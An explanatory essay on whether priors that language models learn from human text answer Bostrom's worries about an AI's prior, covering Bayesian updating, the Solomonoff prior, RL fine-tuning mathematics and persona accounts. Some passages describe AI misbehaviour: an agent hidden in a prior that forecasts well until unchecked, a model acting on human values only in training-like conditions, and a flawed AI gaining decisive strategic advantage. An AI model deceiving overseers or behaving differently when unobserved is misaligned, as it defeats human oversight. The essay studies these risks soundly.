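# Do priors learned from human text remove the old worries about choosing an AI's prior?

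## The 2014 worry about an AI's prior and what counts as a prior in a language model

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before considering the evidence at hand. The term comes from Bayesian statistics and epistemology, where learning means starting from a prior and revising it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Priors became a question in AI safety largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked what could go wrong if people built a machine far more capable than themselves and made a mistake in its basic assumptions. The mistakes he considered included a badly chosen prior, a readiness to chase tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and a wrong rule for reasoning from one's own position as an observer.

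Bostrom wrote as though designers would have to choose an AI's prior. But nobody writes down a prior for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns its expectations from an enormous body of human writing, and later training changes them. Whether this removes the old worries depends on what those worries were and on what counts as a prior in a language model.

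### Bayes' rule and a prior of zero

A stranger owns three coins. Two are fair and one has heads on both sides. She picks a coin at random, tosses it three times and gets heads each time. Before the tosses, the probability that she had picked the two-headed coin was one in three. Bayes' rule turns that prior into a posterior, the probability after the evidence has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

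Here H is the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, E is the evidence of three heads in a row, and P(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so the top of the fraction is 1 × 1/3. A fair coin gives three heads one time in eight, so the overall probability of the evidence is 1 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 2/3, or 5/12. Dividing gives 4/5, so the three tosses raise the probability that the coin has two heads from about 33 percent to 80 percent.

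Suppose another onlooker is certain that the stranger owns no such coin. His P(H) is zero, so the top of the fraction is 1 × 0, and his posterior stays at zero however many heads he sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the steps of updating. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero, then multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they again add up to one. A possibility that starts at zero stays there because zero times any factor is still zero.

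A prior probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, is a dogmatic zero. It behaves quite differently from a prior that is merely tiny. An onlooker who starts at one in a million doubles his odds with every head, passes even odds at the twentieth and stands at 99.9 percent by the thirtieth. Hence the advice that the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule: keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. (Oliver Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken.)

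Bayes' rule does not specify where the prior should come from, and the rules of probability do not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an ornithologist who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Some priors that obey every rule of probability make her more confident that the next raven will be black, while others leave her confidence unchanged or reduce it. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, such as spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to, and they have long argued about that rule. Anyone who builds a Bayesian machine therefore has to make a choice of prior that the theory does not settle.

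### What Bostrom feared

Chapter 13 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers the design choices that an AI project would have to make and justify: the AI's goals, its decision theory (the rule that turns beliefs and goals into actions), its epistemology, and whether humans review its plans before it carries them out. Within a Bayesian framework, Bostrom treated the epistemology as a prior over possible worlds, each a complete way that things could be. No one could write such a prior out as a list. He gave the example of worlds containing only a black-and-white screen of a million pixels, which outnumber all the computations expected to take place in the observable universe. A real machine would have to hold its prior implicitly, in whatever shortcuts it uses to learn.

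Bostrom argued that an AI's epistemology could be sound enough to make it effective in most situations and still be flawed on one matter of crucial importance. Such an AI could be dangerous, whereas one with a sufficiently bad epistemology overall could not be intelligent enough to be very dangerous. He compared the AI with a single flaw to a quick-witted person who holds one false dogma with absolute conviction and uses all that wit to serve it.

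His examples are mostly dogmatic zeros. An AI whose prior gives zero probability to an infinite universe would reject every cosmological theory that implies one, however much astronomical evidence supported it, and might make foolish choices as a result. Another prior might give zero probability to a universe that is not Turing-computable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce its behaviour even in principle. Others might rule out irreducible moral facts or mind-body dualism, the view that minds are something over and above the physical. If the excluded view were true, the AI might pursue its goals in ways that its makers would regard as perverse. One can imagine a machine told to protect conscious beings that protects the wrong things because its prior ruled out the correct account of consciousness.

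The computability example was the least fanciful in 2014, because the best-known formal proposal for an all-purpose prior has this feature. As *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains, that prior favours hypotheses of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning those that a short computer program can generate, and it gives zero probability to any hypothesis that no program can generate. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (Wei Dai, 2010) had already argued that an agent maximising expected utility with such a prior could never realise that the prior is wrong. Suppose the agent came across a black box that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop running. A person who watched the box succeed repeatedly would soon believe that the box could do this, but the agent never would.

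A good reply is that a prior covering every computable way of predicting also covers a program that predicts like a sensible human who has learned to trust the box, provided that human reasoning is computable. With enough data, the agent's forecasts about the box should be about as good as that human's. If so, the zero probability does little harm to the agent's predictions. It could still make its actions worse, since what to do about the box may depend on what the box is as well as on what it will output next. Bostrom said only that the consequences of the assumption are poorly understood.

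The examples also make the danger look more deliberate than it need be. Designers would be more likely to give a live hypothesis zero probability by never thinking of it, since leaving a hypothesis out of the prior gives it zero. In an endnote, Bostrom imagined nineteenth-century scientists listing the possible worlds from the physics they knew. They would probably have missed curved spacetime and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, and he saw no reason to think his own generation was free of such gaps. He suggested that an AI might extend its list of possibilities as it went, or that a mixture of many diverse priors might work. A mixture gives some probability to anything that any of its component priors allows, so a hypothesis gets zero only if every component gives it zero. Whether training on the writing of many people has a similar effect is a question for theory.

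In the passage, Bostrom argued only that a powerful AI could have a flaw of this sort, not that it was likely to. He saw no obvious reason why a machine that was wrong about one important matter could not still be effective enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for enough power to dominate the world. This claim is modest and hard to refute, but how worrying it is depends on how real machines acquire their priors.

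### Beliefs and decisions

The worry about an AI's view of its own position, like the worry about its prior, concerns what the AI believes, but Bostrom's book covers it much more briefly. He mentions anthropics in a single parenthesis, at the end of his examples of faulty priors, as another area where the choice of basic assumptions could be pivotal. Anthropics is the study of how to reason from the fact that one is a particular observer in a particular place and time. Philosophers disagree about its rules, including whether one's own existence is evidence that many observers exist.

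Pascalian muggings, in which a tiny probability of an enormous finite payoff dominates the calculation, appear two pages earlier, under decision theory. They concern how an AI acts on its beliefs. An AI with a faultless prior could correctly judge that a stranger's promise has one chance in a trillion of being honest and still hand over everything it controls, because its rule for action multiplies probabilities by payoffs without limit. A prior learned from people would not prevent this unless the AI also learned how people act on long odds.

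The two kinds of worry overlap in one case. A prior that gave zero probability to every payoff above a certain size would block the mugger's argument, but no evidence could then persuade the AI that larger payoffs were possible.

Bostrom thought the risk of irrecoverable error was larger in decision theory. An AI that starts with a bad enough decision theory may never see a reason to replace it, or may see the reason too late. For example, if an agent gives in to blackmail, changing its decision theory may not help once it has received a threat it finds credible. He suggested a simplified interim theory that would ignore esoteric considerations, but left open whether anyone could make it work.

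### The standard of matching human principles

Bostrom was more hopeful about the prior. He expected abundant evidence and analysis to eliminate the effect of moderate differences between priors, so designers would only need to avoid a prior so extreme that the AI could never learn vital truths. According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, the underlying result is that two Bayesian agents can each be certain that shared evidence will bring their posteriors together, as long as their priors assign zero probability to the same events.

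For the differences that evidence cannot remove, Bostrom suggested that a good aim would be to give the AI "fundamental epistemological principles that match those governing our own thinking". If an AI's principles differed from ours, he argued, we would have to conclude that it was reasoning incorrectly if we applied our own standards consistently. He thought the AI should revise everything less basic for itself as it learns, since there would be little point in a superintelligence that deferred to human preconceptions.

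It is not obvious which principles fundamentally govern human thinking. Dai pointed out that people once had no concept of probability, then worked out how to value gambles, then arrived at Bayesian updating and the program-based universal prior, and had lately begun to suspect that these too were wrong or incomplete. The ability to make such revisions is presumably part of what governs human thinking, and it doesn't look like the operation of a fixed prior. Dai did not know where this ability came from. He wrote that nearly every possible mind might have it, that evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else, or that humans might have been lucky. An AI's makers have less to fear from a bad starting point if nearly every mind has the ability, but if humans got it by luck, the makers would have to find a way to pass it on even though nobody can describe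 it.

Learning from human text looks promising here because people show some of their reasoning in what they write, as when they cite evidence, change their minds, or complain when others refuse to. A machine that learned to predict such writing might absorb the principles behind it without anyone having to state them. But human text also includes horoscopes, propaganda and the confident errors of every period, and Bostrom's standard requires a match with human principles of reasoning, not human opinions. A machine could also learn how people write about evidence without responding to evidence as they do.

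### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The kettle began to", a good model puts much of its probability on "boil" and "whistle" and very little on "parliament".

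Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The developer runs the network over a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program compares these with the actual next token and slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers so that this token would have received a higher probability. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This penalty grows as p shrinks. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

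A great deal of knowledge helps with predicting the next token. Having learned some chemistry, for example, helps a network predict how a chemistry textbook continues. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it, so a network that predicts single tokens also defines a probability distribution over entire texts. This stage of training produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

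Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, using much the same next-token method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are graded by human raters, by a second model trained to imitate the raters, or by an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Training then makes highly graded answers more probable.

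Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards what people wrote. Reinforcement learning then moves its answers towards those that get high grades, and graders may reward answers that express uncertainty accurately or may just prefer ones that sound confident. The assistant that people talk to may therefore not have kept the prior that the model learned from human text.

### Four things that people call a model's prior

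Bostrom added in an endnote that he did not mean to assume an AI's goals, decision theory and epistemology must be neatly separable. A language model has no separate component where its developers could look up the prior, and people use "the model's prior" to mean at least four different things.

Some people use "prior" to mean the learning tendencies of the network and its training method. Two networks of different design can fit the same examples equally well and then disagree about a new case, just as two coherent reasoners can see the same hundred ravens and disagree about the next one. The design and training method favour some patterns over others before the network has seen any text. Of the things called a prior, these tendencies are the closest to Bostrom's definition, an assignment of probabilities prior to all perceptual evidence. They are also the one kind that does not come from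 human writing. Engineers still choose this prior by choosing an architecture and a training procedure, but they cannot directly determine the probabilities their choice implies. To find out what a network favours, researchers have to train it and look at what it learned.

Others use "prior" to mean the distribution over text that the model has learned by the end of pretraining. Relative to the training data, this is more like a posterior, but it comes before a user's question, and in Bayesian learning the posterior from one step serves as the prior for the next. However, the distribution gives the probability that a certain sentence comes next in a document, which can be far from the probability that the sentence is true. For example, newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, and a story that opens with "Once upon a time" is quite likely to mention a dragon. Beliefs about the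 world have to be inferred from this distribution, and the inference can go wrong.

The assistant may also state a probability, such as "about 30 percent" when asked whether a company will miss a deadline. That figure is text, and post-training has shaped it along with the rest of the answer. Researchers also infer an elicited prior by asking a model many designed questions and finding the prior that would best explain its answers. This describes how the model answers questions of that kind, but it does not show that the network uses any such set of probabilities when it does something else.

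Finally, one can ignore what the assistant states and infer probabilities from its choices, an old idea in the study of human belief. If someone will pay at most $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, she acts as though the probability of rain were 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the standard objection that a person who hates the anxiety of betting may turn down a favorable bet on something she is nearly sure of. A language model presumably has no such anxiety, but training could have made it cautious in ways that have the same effect on its choices.

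In practice, the probabilities a language model states can differ from those its actions imply. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give with the actions they take when a prompt also tells them how to decide. For capable models, the stated probabilities were good evidence of belief, but a model's action did not always fit both its stated probability and its instructions. Among the paper's three illustrative models, which range from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest followed the instructions most closely. Even the weaker models varied their choices systematically, as if the choices reflected some degree of belief. The paper's interpretation is that such a belief need not take the form of a probability. The gap narrows as models improve, which is encouraging, but agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its actions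 would not make either correct.

Evidence about one of these four things therefore may not hold for another. A base model may assign a substantial probability to a text asserting that the universe is infinite, while the assistant made from it gives the claim a probability of zero when asked. Another assistant may give a probability of 10 percent but never act as though the claim could be true. Choices matter most for Bostrom's worry, because an AI does its damage by acting. They are also the hardest to interpret, because every choice combines a belief with a rule for acting on it. The same refusal can come from a probability near zero or from a cautious rule applied to a much higher one.

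## What theory says about priors learned from human text

The clearest danger on Bostrom's list was a prior that gives something true a probability of zero, which no evidence could then raise. The mathematics of pretraining makes it hard for a model to end up with such a prior by accident, but it protects against less than it first appears to.

### Log loss and softmax

Pretraining reduces log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit. It is 13.8 when p is one in a million and infinite when p is zero, so giving the actual next token zero probability even once in the training text would make the average loss infinite, however well the network predicted everything else.

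The last step of the network's calculation excludes zeros in any case. For each token i in its vocabulary, the network computes a score z_i, which can be any finite number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, so every token gets a positive probability. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 10 and −10, the second would have a probability of about two in a billion. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite text also gets a positive probability, including nonsense and claims that nobody has made. Every language model is therefore "open-minded" in Neth's technical sense, which means that it rules out no finite opening sequence.

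A positive probability can still be far too small. Average log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so a perfectly trained network would give a one-in-a-million continuation a probability of one in a million. But giving it one in a billion would barely raise the average loss. The extra penalty of 6.9 would apply only once in a million predictions, and the average loss would rise by about 0.000006. Almost any improvement on common words would lower the loss by more than that.

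If a token never follows a certain context in the training text, every example of that context lowers the token's score by an amount proportional to its remaining probability. These updates shrink as the probability falls, so it keeps falling but never reaches zero. Pretraining therefore guards against dogmatic priors of exactly zero, but does little about priors that are positive but so close to zero that no evidence or training will raise them in practice.

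### Where zeros come back

People who run language models often sample from only part of the distribution. Nucleus sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 95 percent, sets the rest to zero and rescales what is left. If a model gives 60 percent to "boil", 30 to "whistle", 6 to "steam" and 4 to everything else after "The kettle began to", the program keeps those three words and can never produce "sing" next. These zeros come from the sampling procedure, not the network's own calculation, so the network can still continue the text if a user types that the kettle began to sing.

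Rounding can also produce zeros, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a token whose score is 18 below the top score gets a probability of exactly zero. In the 32-bit format, the gap has to be about 104. Software can avoid most of these zeros by working with the logarithm of the probability, because either format can store a number like −18.

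A more serious limit concerns what the positive probabilities are probabilities of. Softmax guarantees some probability for the sentence "The universe is uncomputable", and this is a different thing from giving the hypothesis some weight. Imagine a model that reads a record of coin tosses. Before the first toss, it gives one chance in three to the sentence "This coin has two heads". After thirty heads in a row, it still gives heads 50 percent on the next toss. The sentence had plenty of probability, but the hypothesis had no influence on the forecast. A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis h a weight w_h and forecasts with the weighted average:

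P(next) = Σ_h w_h × P_h(next)

Researchers can test the weights in a model's prior by examining its forecasts and how they change as evidence arrives. This test is awkward for uncomputable processes. A language model is a program, so its forecasts are all computable and cannot exactly match the behavior of an uncomputable process. At most, the model can predict what people would expect of such a process and what they would write about it.

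### The Solomonoff prior

The program-based prior that Dai criticised comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked it out in the 1960s. In the introductory dialogue Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, it is the answer to how one would predict any sequence given unlimited computing power. The method runs every possible program and forecasts with a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The prior probability of a sequence that begins with the string b is

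λ(b) = Σ 2^(−length of ρ)

where the sum covers every minimal program ρ whose output begins with b. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. A million zeros in a row get a relatively high prior, since a two-line program prints them.

The attraction of this prior is a guarantee. Suppose that some computable predictor Q has weight w in the mixture M. For any sequence x, M(x) is at least w × Q(x), and taking logarithms gives

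−log M(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + log(1/w)

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, which exceeds Q's by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence. If Q takes a program of 1,000 bits, the mixture's total loss is at most 693 nats higher than Q's. The mixture contains every computable predictor, so if a program could reproduce the mathematician Terence Tao, the dialogue's example, the mixture contains a copy of him. Developers train language models on the same log loss, but pretraining doesn't give them this guarantee. A network has a fixed size and a limited number of steps for each token, and training finds whatever patterns it can reach under those limits.

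The choice of programming language affects which hypotheses count as simple. Neth illustrates this with an old puzzle about emeralds. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" has a shorter program than "all emeralds are grue" in an ordinary language, but a longer one in a sufficiently odd language. A prior built on the odd language favours blue for the next emerald.

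Adding hypotheses to the prior does not stop it from assigning zero probability to some possibilities either. Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* considers a broader prior that gives weight to anything one can describe in some powerful logic. Alfred Tarski proved that such a logic cannot define truth for its own statements. If an alien claimed to own a device that decides which of those statements are true, the broader prior would give the claim zero probability, whereas a person would give it a small positive one. A stronger logic could describe that device, but it could not describe one that decides the truth of the stronger logic's own statements.

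One commenter objected that such a device is inconceivable, because a machine inside the universe that settled every truth about the universe would have to answer questions about its own answers. The reply was that the device need only settle the truths of the logic, which may be simpler than the universe containing it. This seems right to me to the extent that people, and a language model trained on their discussions, can at least discuss such a device without contradiction.

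### Putnam's argument and Neth's dilemma

The Solomonoff prior is also impractical, because no algorithm can compute it. Any real system has to use a computable prior, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior fails on some computable sequence. Neth describes how to construct such an infinite sequence for any computable predictor of zeros and ones. The sequence starts with a 0. Each later digit is a 1 if the predictor, given the digits so far, assigns a probability below one half to a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

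A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and doing the opposite. At every step after the first, however, the predictor gives the actual digit a probability of at most one half, which is no better than a coin flip. Its probability for the first n digits is therefore at most (1/2)^(n−1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

This is consistent with softmax, because every finite opening of the sequence has positive probability and only the endless sequence has probability zero.

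Putnam's argument applies to language models too, because a model allowed only the tokens "0" and "1", with their probabilities rescaled, is a computable predictor. The result is slightly worse for a model that reads only the most recent N tokens. Each new digit of the sequence constructed against it depends only on the previous N digits, which have finitely many arrangements, so the sequence must eventually enter a repeating cycle. The model does no better than chance on any repetition, although the cycle might be far too long to fit in the text it can read at once.

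This result gives little cause for alarm. The sequence is specific to its predictor, and the obvious program for generating it contains a complete copy of the model. We have no reason to expect nature to produce a sequence that defeats one particular network. An opponent in a game might produce one if it had a copy of the model, but the model could limit the damage by choosing its moves at random. If human reasoning is computable, Putnam's argument also applies to people. It gives no reason to think that a language model falls short of Bostrom's standard of matching human principles.

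Neth's own contribution is a dilemma for defenders of the Solomonoff prior, whose answer to one problem undermines their answer to another. They answer the emerald problem by pointing out that priors based on different programming languages give zero probability to the same events, so enough data will almost surely bring them together. They answer the problem of computing the prior by approximating it, for example by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. But two computable approximations can have different Putnam sequences, and each may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. The convergence theorem then no longer applies.

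Neth draws on a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. One could try to avoid this by requiring all approximations to give zero probability to the same things, but that would build in assumptions about the world that the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. Neth also does not think that a machine could have the ideal prior and use its program only to report approximate values, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

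Bostrom expected evidence to wash out moderate differences between priors, but the dilemma means this holds only under a condition. The condition probably matters little for language models, because the theorems concern endless data and any two models with softmax outputs give positive probability to every finite text. Their forecasts after a few hundred emeralds depend on how large their probabilities are, and the convergence theorems don't constrain those forecasts even when they apply.

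### What reinforcement learning can raise

Post-training changes the probabilities again, and for one common form of reinforcement learning the ideal result has an exact formula. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the old model gives to an answer y, let π(y) be the new model's probability, and let r(y) be the reward. The developer wants a high average reward but charges the new model for moving away from the old one. The aim is to maximise

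Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two are the same. The number β sets the price of moving away. Now define a third distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first part does not depend on π, so the best the new model can do is to bring the divergence to zero by making π equal to π*.

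The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. It multiplies each old probability by this factor and rescales the result. An old probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward, but a small positive one can grow by many orders of magnitude. For example, if an answer has an old probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β is 0.05, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. The answer's new probability is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. With β at 0.03, it would be 99.7 percent.

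The same formula shows how much of the human-derived prior survives. If graders reward two answers equally, the ratio between their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the old model. But even a small difference in reward can change that ratio greatly. If graders give a confident answer 0.2 more than a hesitant one, and β is again 0.05, the odds in favour of the confident answer rise by a factor of about 55.

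All this describes perfect training. In practice, the model has to produce an answer before anyone can reward it, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹² appears about once in a trillion attempts. A developer who sampled ten billion answers would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Dropping the KL penalty would not help, because training still could not reward an answer that was never sampled.

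The calculation overstates the wait in some cases. If a million different wordings express the same idea, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², the idea has a probability of one in a million. Rewarding partly correct answers can also make a rare correct answer more likely in stages, because a change to the network affects similar answers together. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the wait by showing the model the answer. At a probability of 10⁻¹², that answer produces a log loss of 27.6 and a correspondingly strong training signal. Whether a prior is effectively zero therefore depends on the training method as well as the probability, and experimenters have measured how far reinforcement learning can reach.

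### A mixture of writers

Bostrom hoped that a mixture of many diverse priors might leave fewer gaps than any one of them. Text by millions of people looks like the raw material for such a mixture. To predict the next words of an unsigned page, it helps to work out what kind of person wrote it, and an ideal predictor would calculate

P(next | text) = Σ_a P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

where a runs over the kinds of writer.

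However, a component of this mixture gains weight by predicting the text on the page, when it should gain weight by predicting the world, as in the mixture Bostrom had in mind. Suppose that 99 writers in 100 accept that the Earth is round, and that a page opens with phrases a thousand times as common among those who deny it. The odds that a denier wrote the page are then 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91 percent. An ideal predictor will therefore expect more denial, even though it has learned only about the author and not about the Earth.

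The mixture also has any gap that all its writers have in common. For example, a network trained only on the writing of 1890 would give a correct statement of general relativity nonzero probability, but only because softmax does so for every sentence.

An assistant has to answer in one voice, so post-training must in effect choose among the writers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this process. In its account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Formally, pretraining supplies a distribution over personas, and each training example counts as evidence. Hypotheses about the Assistant gain weight if they predict the example and lose weight if they predict the opposite, which produces a posterior.

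The persona account explains some odd results. Marks and colleagues cite a model that other researchers fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds. It could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying there were 38 US states. On this account, the old names were evidence about who was speaking, so the model's answers also reflected that speaker's other beliefs. An assistant's prior would then depend heavily on which character its training examples happen to suggest.

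A stricter version of the idea treats all fine-tuning as conditioning, so the finished assistant still only predicts text. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and one of their own tests shows the problem. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant should calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, it should write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off as the coin lands, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

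The result held across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, while the base model typically stayed near 50 percent. The network had learned the right probability for a coin from human text, and training it as an assistant made its forecast less accurate, even in a passage written in the user's voice. We can't tell from this test whether the model expected the pleasant outcome or was steering away from the unpleasant one.

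### Predicting human reasoning and sharing it

Even a perfect predictor of human text might not reason as humans do. In a short post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Someone can fill a page by multiplying pairs of prime numbers and listing each product before its factors, but a reader would have to factorise each product to predict what comes next. He also gave the example of an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make, and can play him convincingly without being prone to those mistakes herself. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if systems trained on this different and harder task ended up thinking the way humans do.

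A network trained on human text could imitate a dogmatist as an actress would, without sharing the dogma, so the horoscopes and propaganda in that text need not corrupt the network's own forecasts. For the same reason, it could imitate a careful scientist without being one.

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky's conclusion went further than his argument supported, because his examples describe the training task but don't show what sort of network it produces. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quoted an earlier essay, *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, which described the aim of such training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". On that view, it is natural to call the trained network a simulator. Another commenter compared the task with predicting the activity of light-sensitive cells in the human eye. No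 human can do that perfectly, but everyone does it well enough to get by, so whether a prediction task is harder than being human depends on the standard of success. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that, at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data.

These replies weaken the inference that a strange task produces a strange mind, but they do not show that the mind is familiar. A network of limited size will use whatever works. Following the human method is probably the way to predict the next line of a worked multiplication that takes the least capacity, but guessing an author's age from punctuation may rely on cues that no human would notice. Such a network would probably contain some human reasoning and some that is nothing like it, with no guarantee that it would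 use the human kind on the questions Bostrom cared about.

Marks and colleagues give the resemblance more weight. They write that human concepts and ways of thinking appear to be the native language of AI assistants, and they cite evidence that networks represent the Assistant's traits much as they represent those of characters in pretraining text. They explain unhuman mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, as a network's failed attempts to portray a competent character. This is plausible, but it makes their account harder to refute. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, and they expect that much more post-training would give other sources of goal-directed behaviour more room to develop. There is a wider dispute about whether these systems have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026),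 in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

The text also may not come from humans. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a predictor may end up predicting the output of other AI systems, possibly without its users knowing. To address this, it proposes wording the model's input so that a human is the most likely author. It still calls using predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities out of language models.

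Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose take the most optimistic position in the dispute. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* argued that AI systems would learn human values early in training, and it put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* welcomes the essay's arguments but disputes that figure as much too low. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* accepts that an AI will easily predict what people want, but objects that it may act accordingly only in conditions like those of its training. Evolution provides a comparison, since people understand that birth control reduces their number of descendants but use it anyway because something else motivates them. The analogous failure for a prior would be a system that can write out what a sensible person would conclude from the evidence but acts on some other estimate.

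The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in a more moderate defence, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. The philosophy he has in mind extends concepts to unfamiliar cases by adjusting general principles and intuitions about examples until they fit together. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do this in ways that humans would endorse, and is mainly concerned with whether they will be disposed to. He suspects that no objectively correct method exists for some questions, especially in ethics, so that training an AI would resemble raising it in a particular culture. Experiments also offer less correction in philosophy than in forecasting, where one can wait and see whether a prediction was right.

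Carlsmith does not think that everything depends on success here. An AI needs no subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is forbidden, and his companion essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe motives need not be especially human. But he gives examples where it could matter a great deal whether an AI reasons as humans would. One is the line between honest persuasion and manipulation, which an AI far better than people at predicting their reactions would constantly have to judge. Others are decision theory and policy choices that require reasonable credences over rival positions. Those are close to Bostrom's cases, and in them it is important to distinguish, as Carlsmith does, between knowing human standards of reasoning and applying them, because human text very probably teaches a network what those standards are but gives a weaker reason to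 expect the network to apply them.

### Christiano's proposal to use human priors

In 2020, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, assumed that a neural network's prior, meaning its learning tendencies, would differ from a human's, and he regarded the difference as a safety problem. In a standard illustration, a network is trained on photographs in which every husky stands on snow. It may learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, and then fail to recognize a husky standing on grass. A person would find that rule absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

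Christiano also had a stranger worry, which he first developed for priors like Solomonoff's. An intelligent agent could think of a better starting point for predicting the world than a random program, if only by ignoring worlds that contain no thinkers. If a short program specifies such an agent, the mixture of programs may make its best predictions by simulating the agent and copying its forecasts. The agent might forecast well for its own purposes, and stop when nobody could check its forecasts. Christiano thought something similar could happen in neural networks, but was unsure how serious it would be in practice.

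His proposal, which he called learning the prior, was to let human judgement decide between hypotheses. Suppose there are too many past cases for anyone to read. The procedure looks for a text Z, a few pages of background assumptions and rules of thumb, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a human finds the text Z, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a human who assumes Z would give to outcome y in case x. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with a human supplying both the prior and the likelihood. A network learns to imitate the human's forecasts so that the search can cover millions of cases. In the photograph example, a Z that defines huskies by the snow and a Z that describes a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog fit the past photographs equally well, so the second wins because humans find it more plausible. The network then predicts what a human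 who assumes that Z would say about new photographs.

One obvious objection is that the imitating network has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that people can label a random sample of the questions the network will face, so it no longer has to extend a rule from one kind of case to another. This secures good answers on average but leaves a risk of rare, disastrous ones. The search for Z could also be very hard, and a Z of only a few pages would limit the forecasts to roughly human quality. To get better forecasts, Christiano wanted Z to grow into something like a library, which people would judge with help from AI systems, using unproven methods. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a later restatement, describes the idea as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

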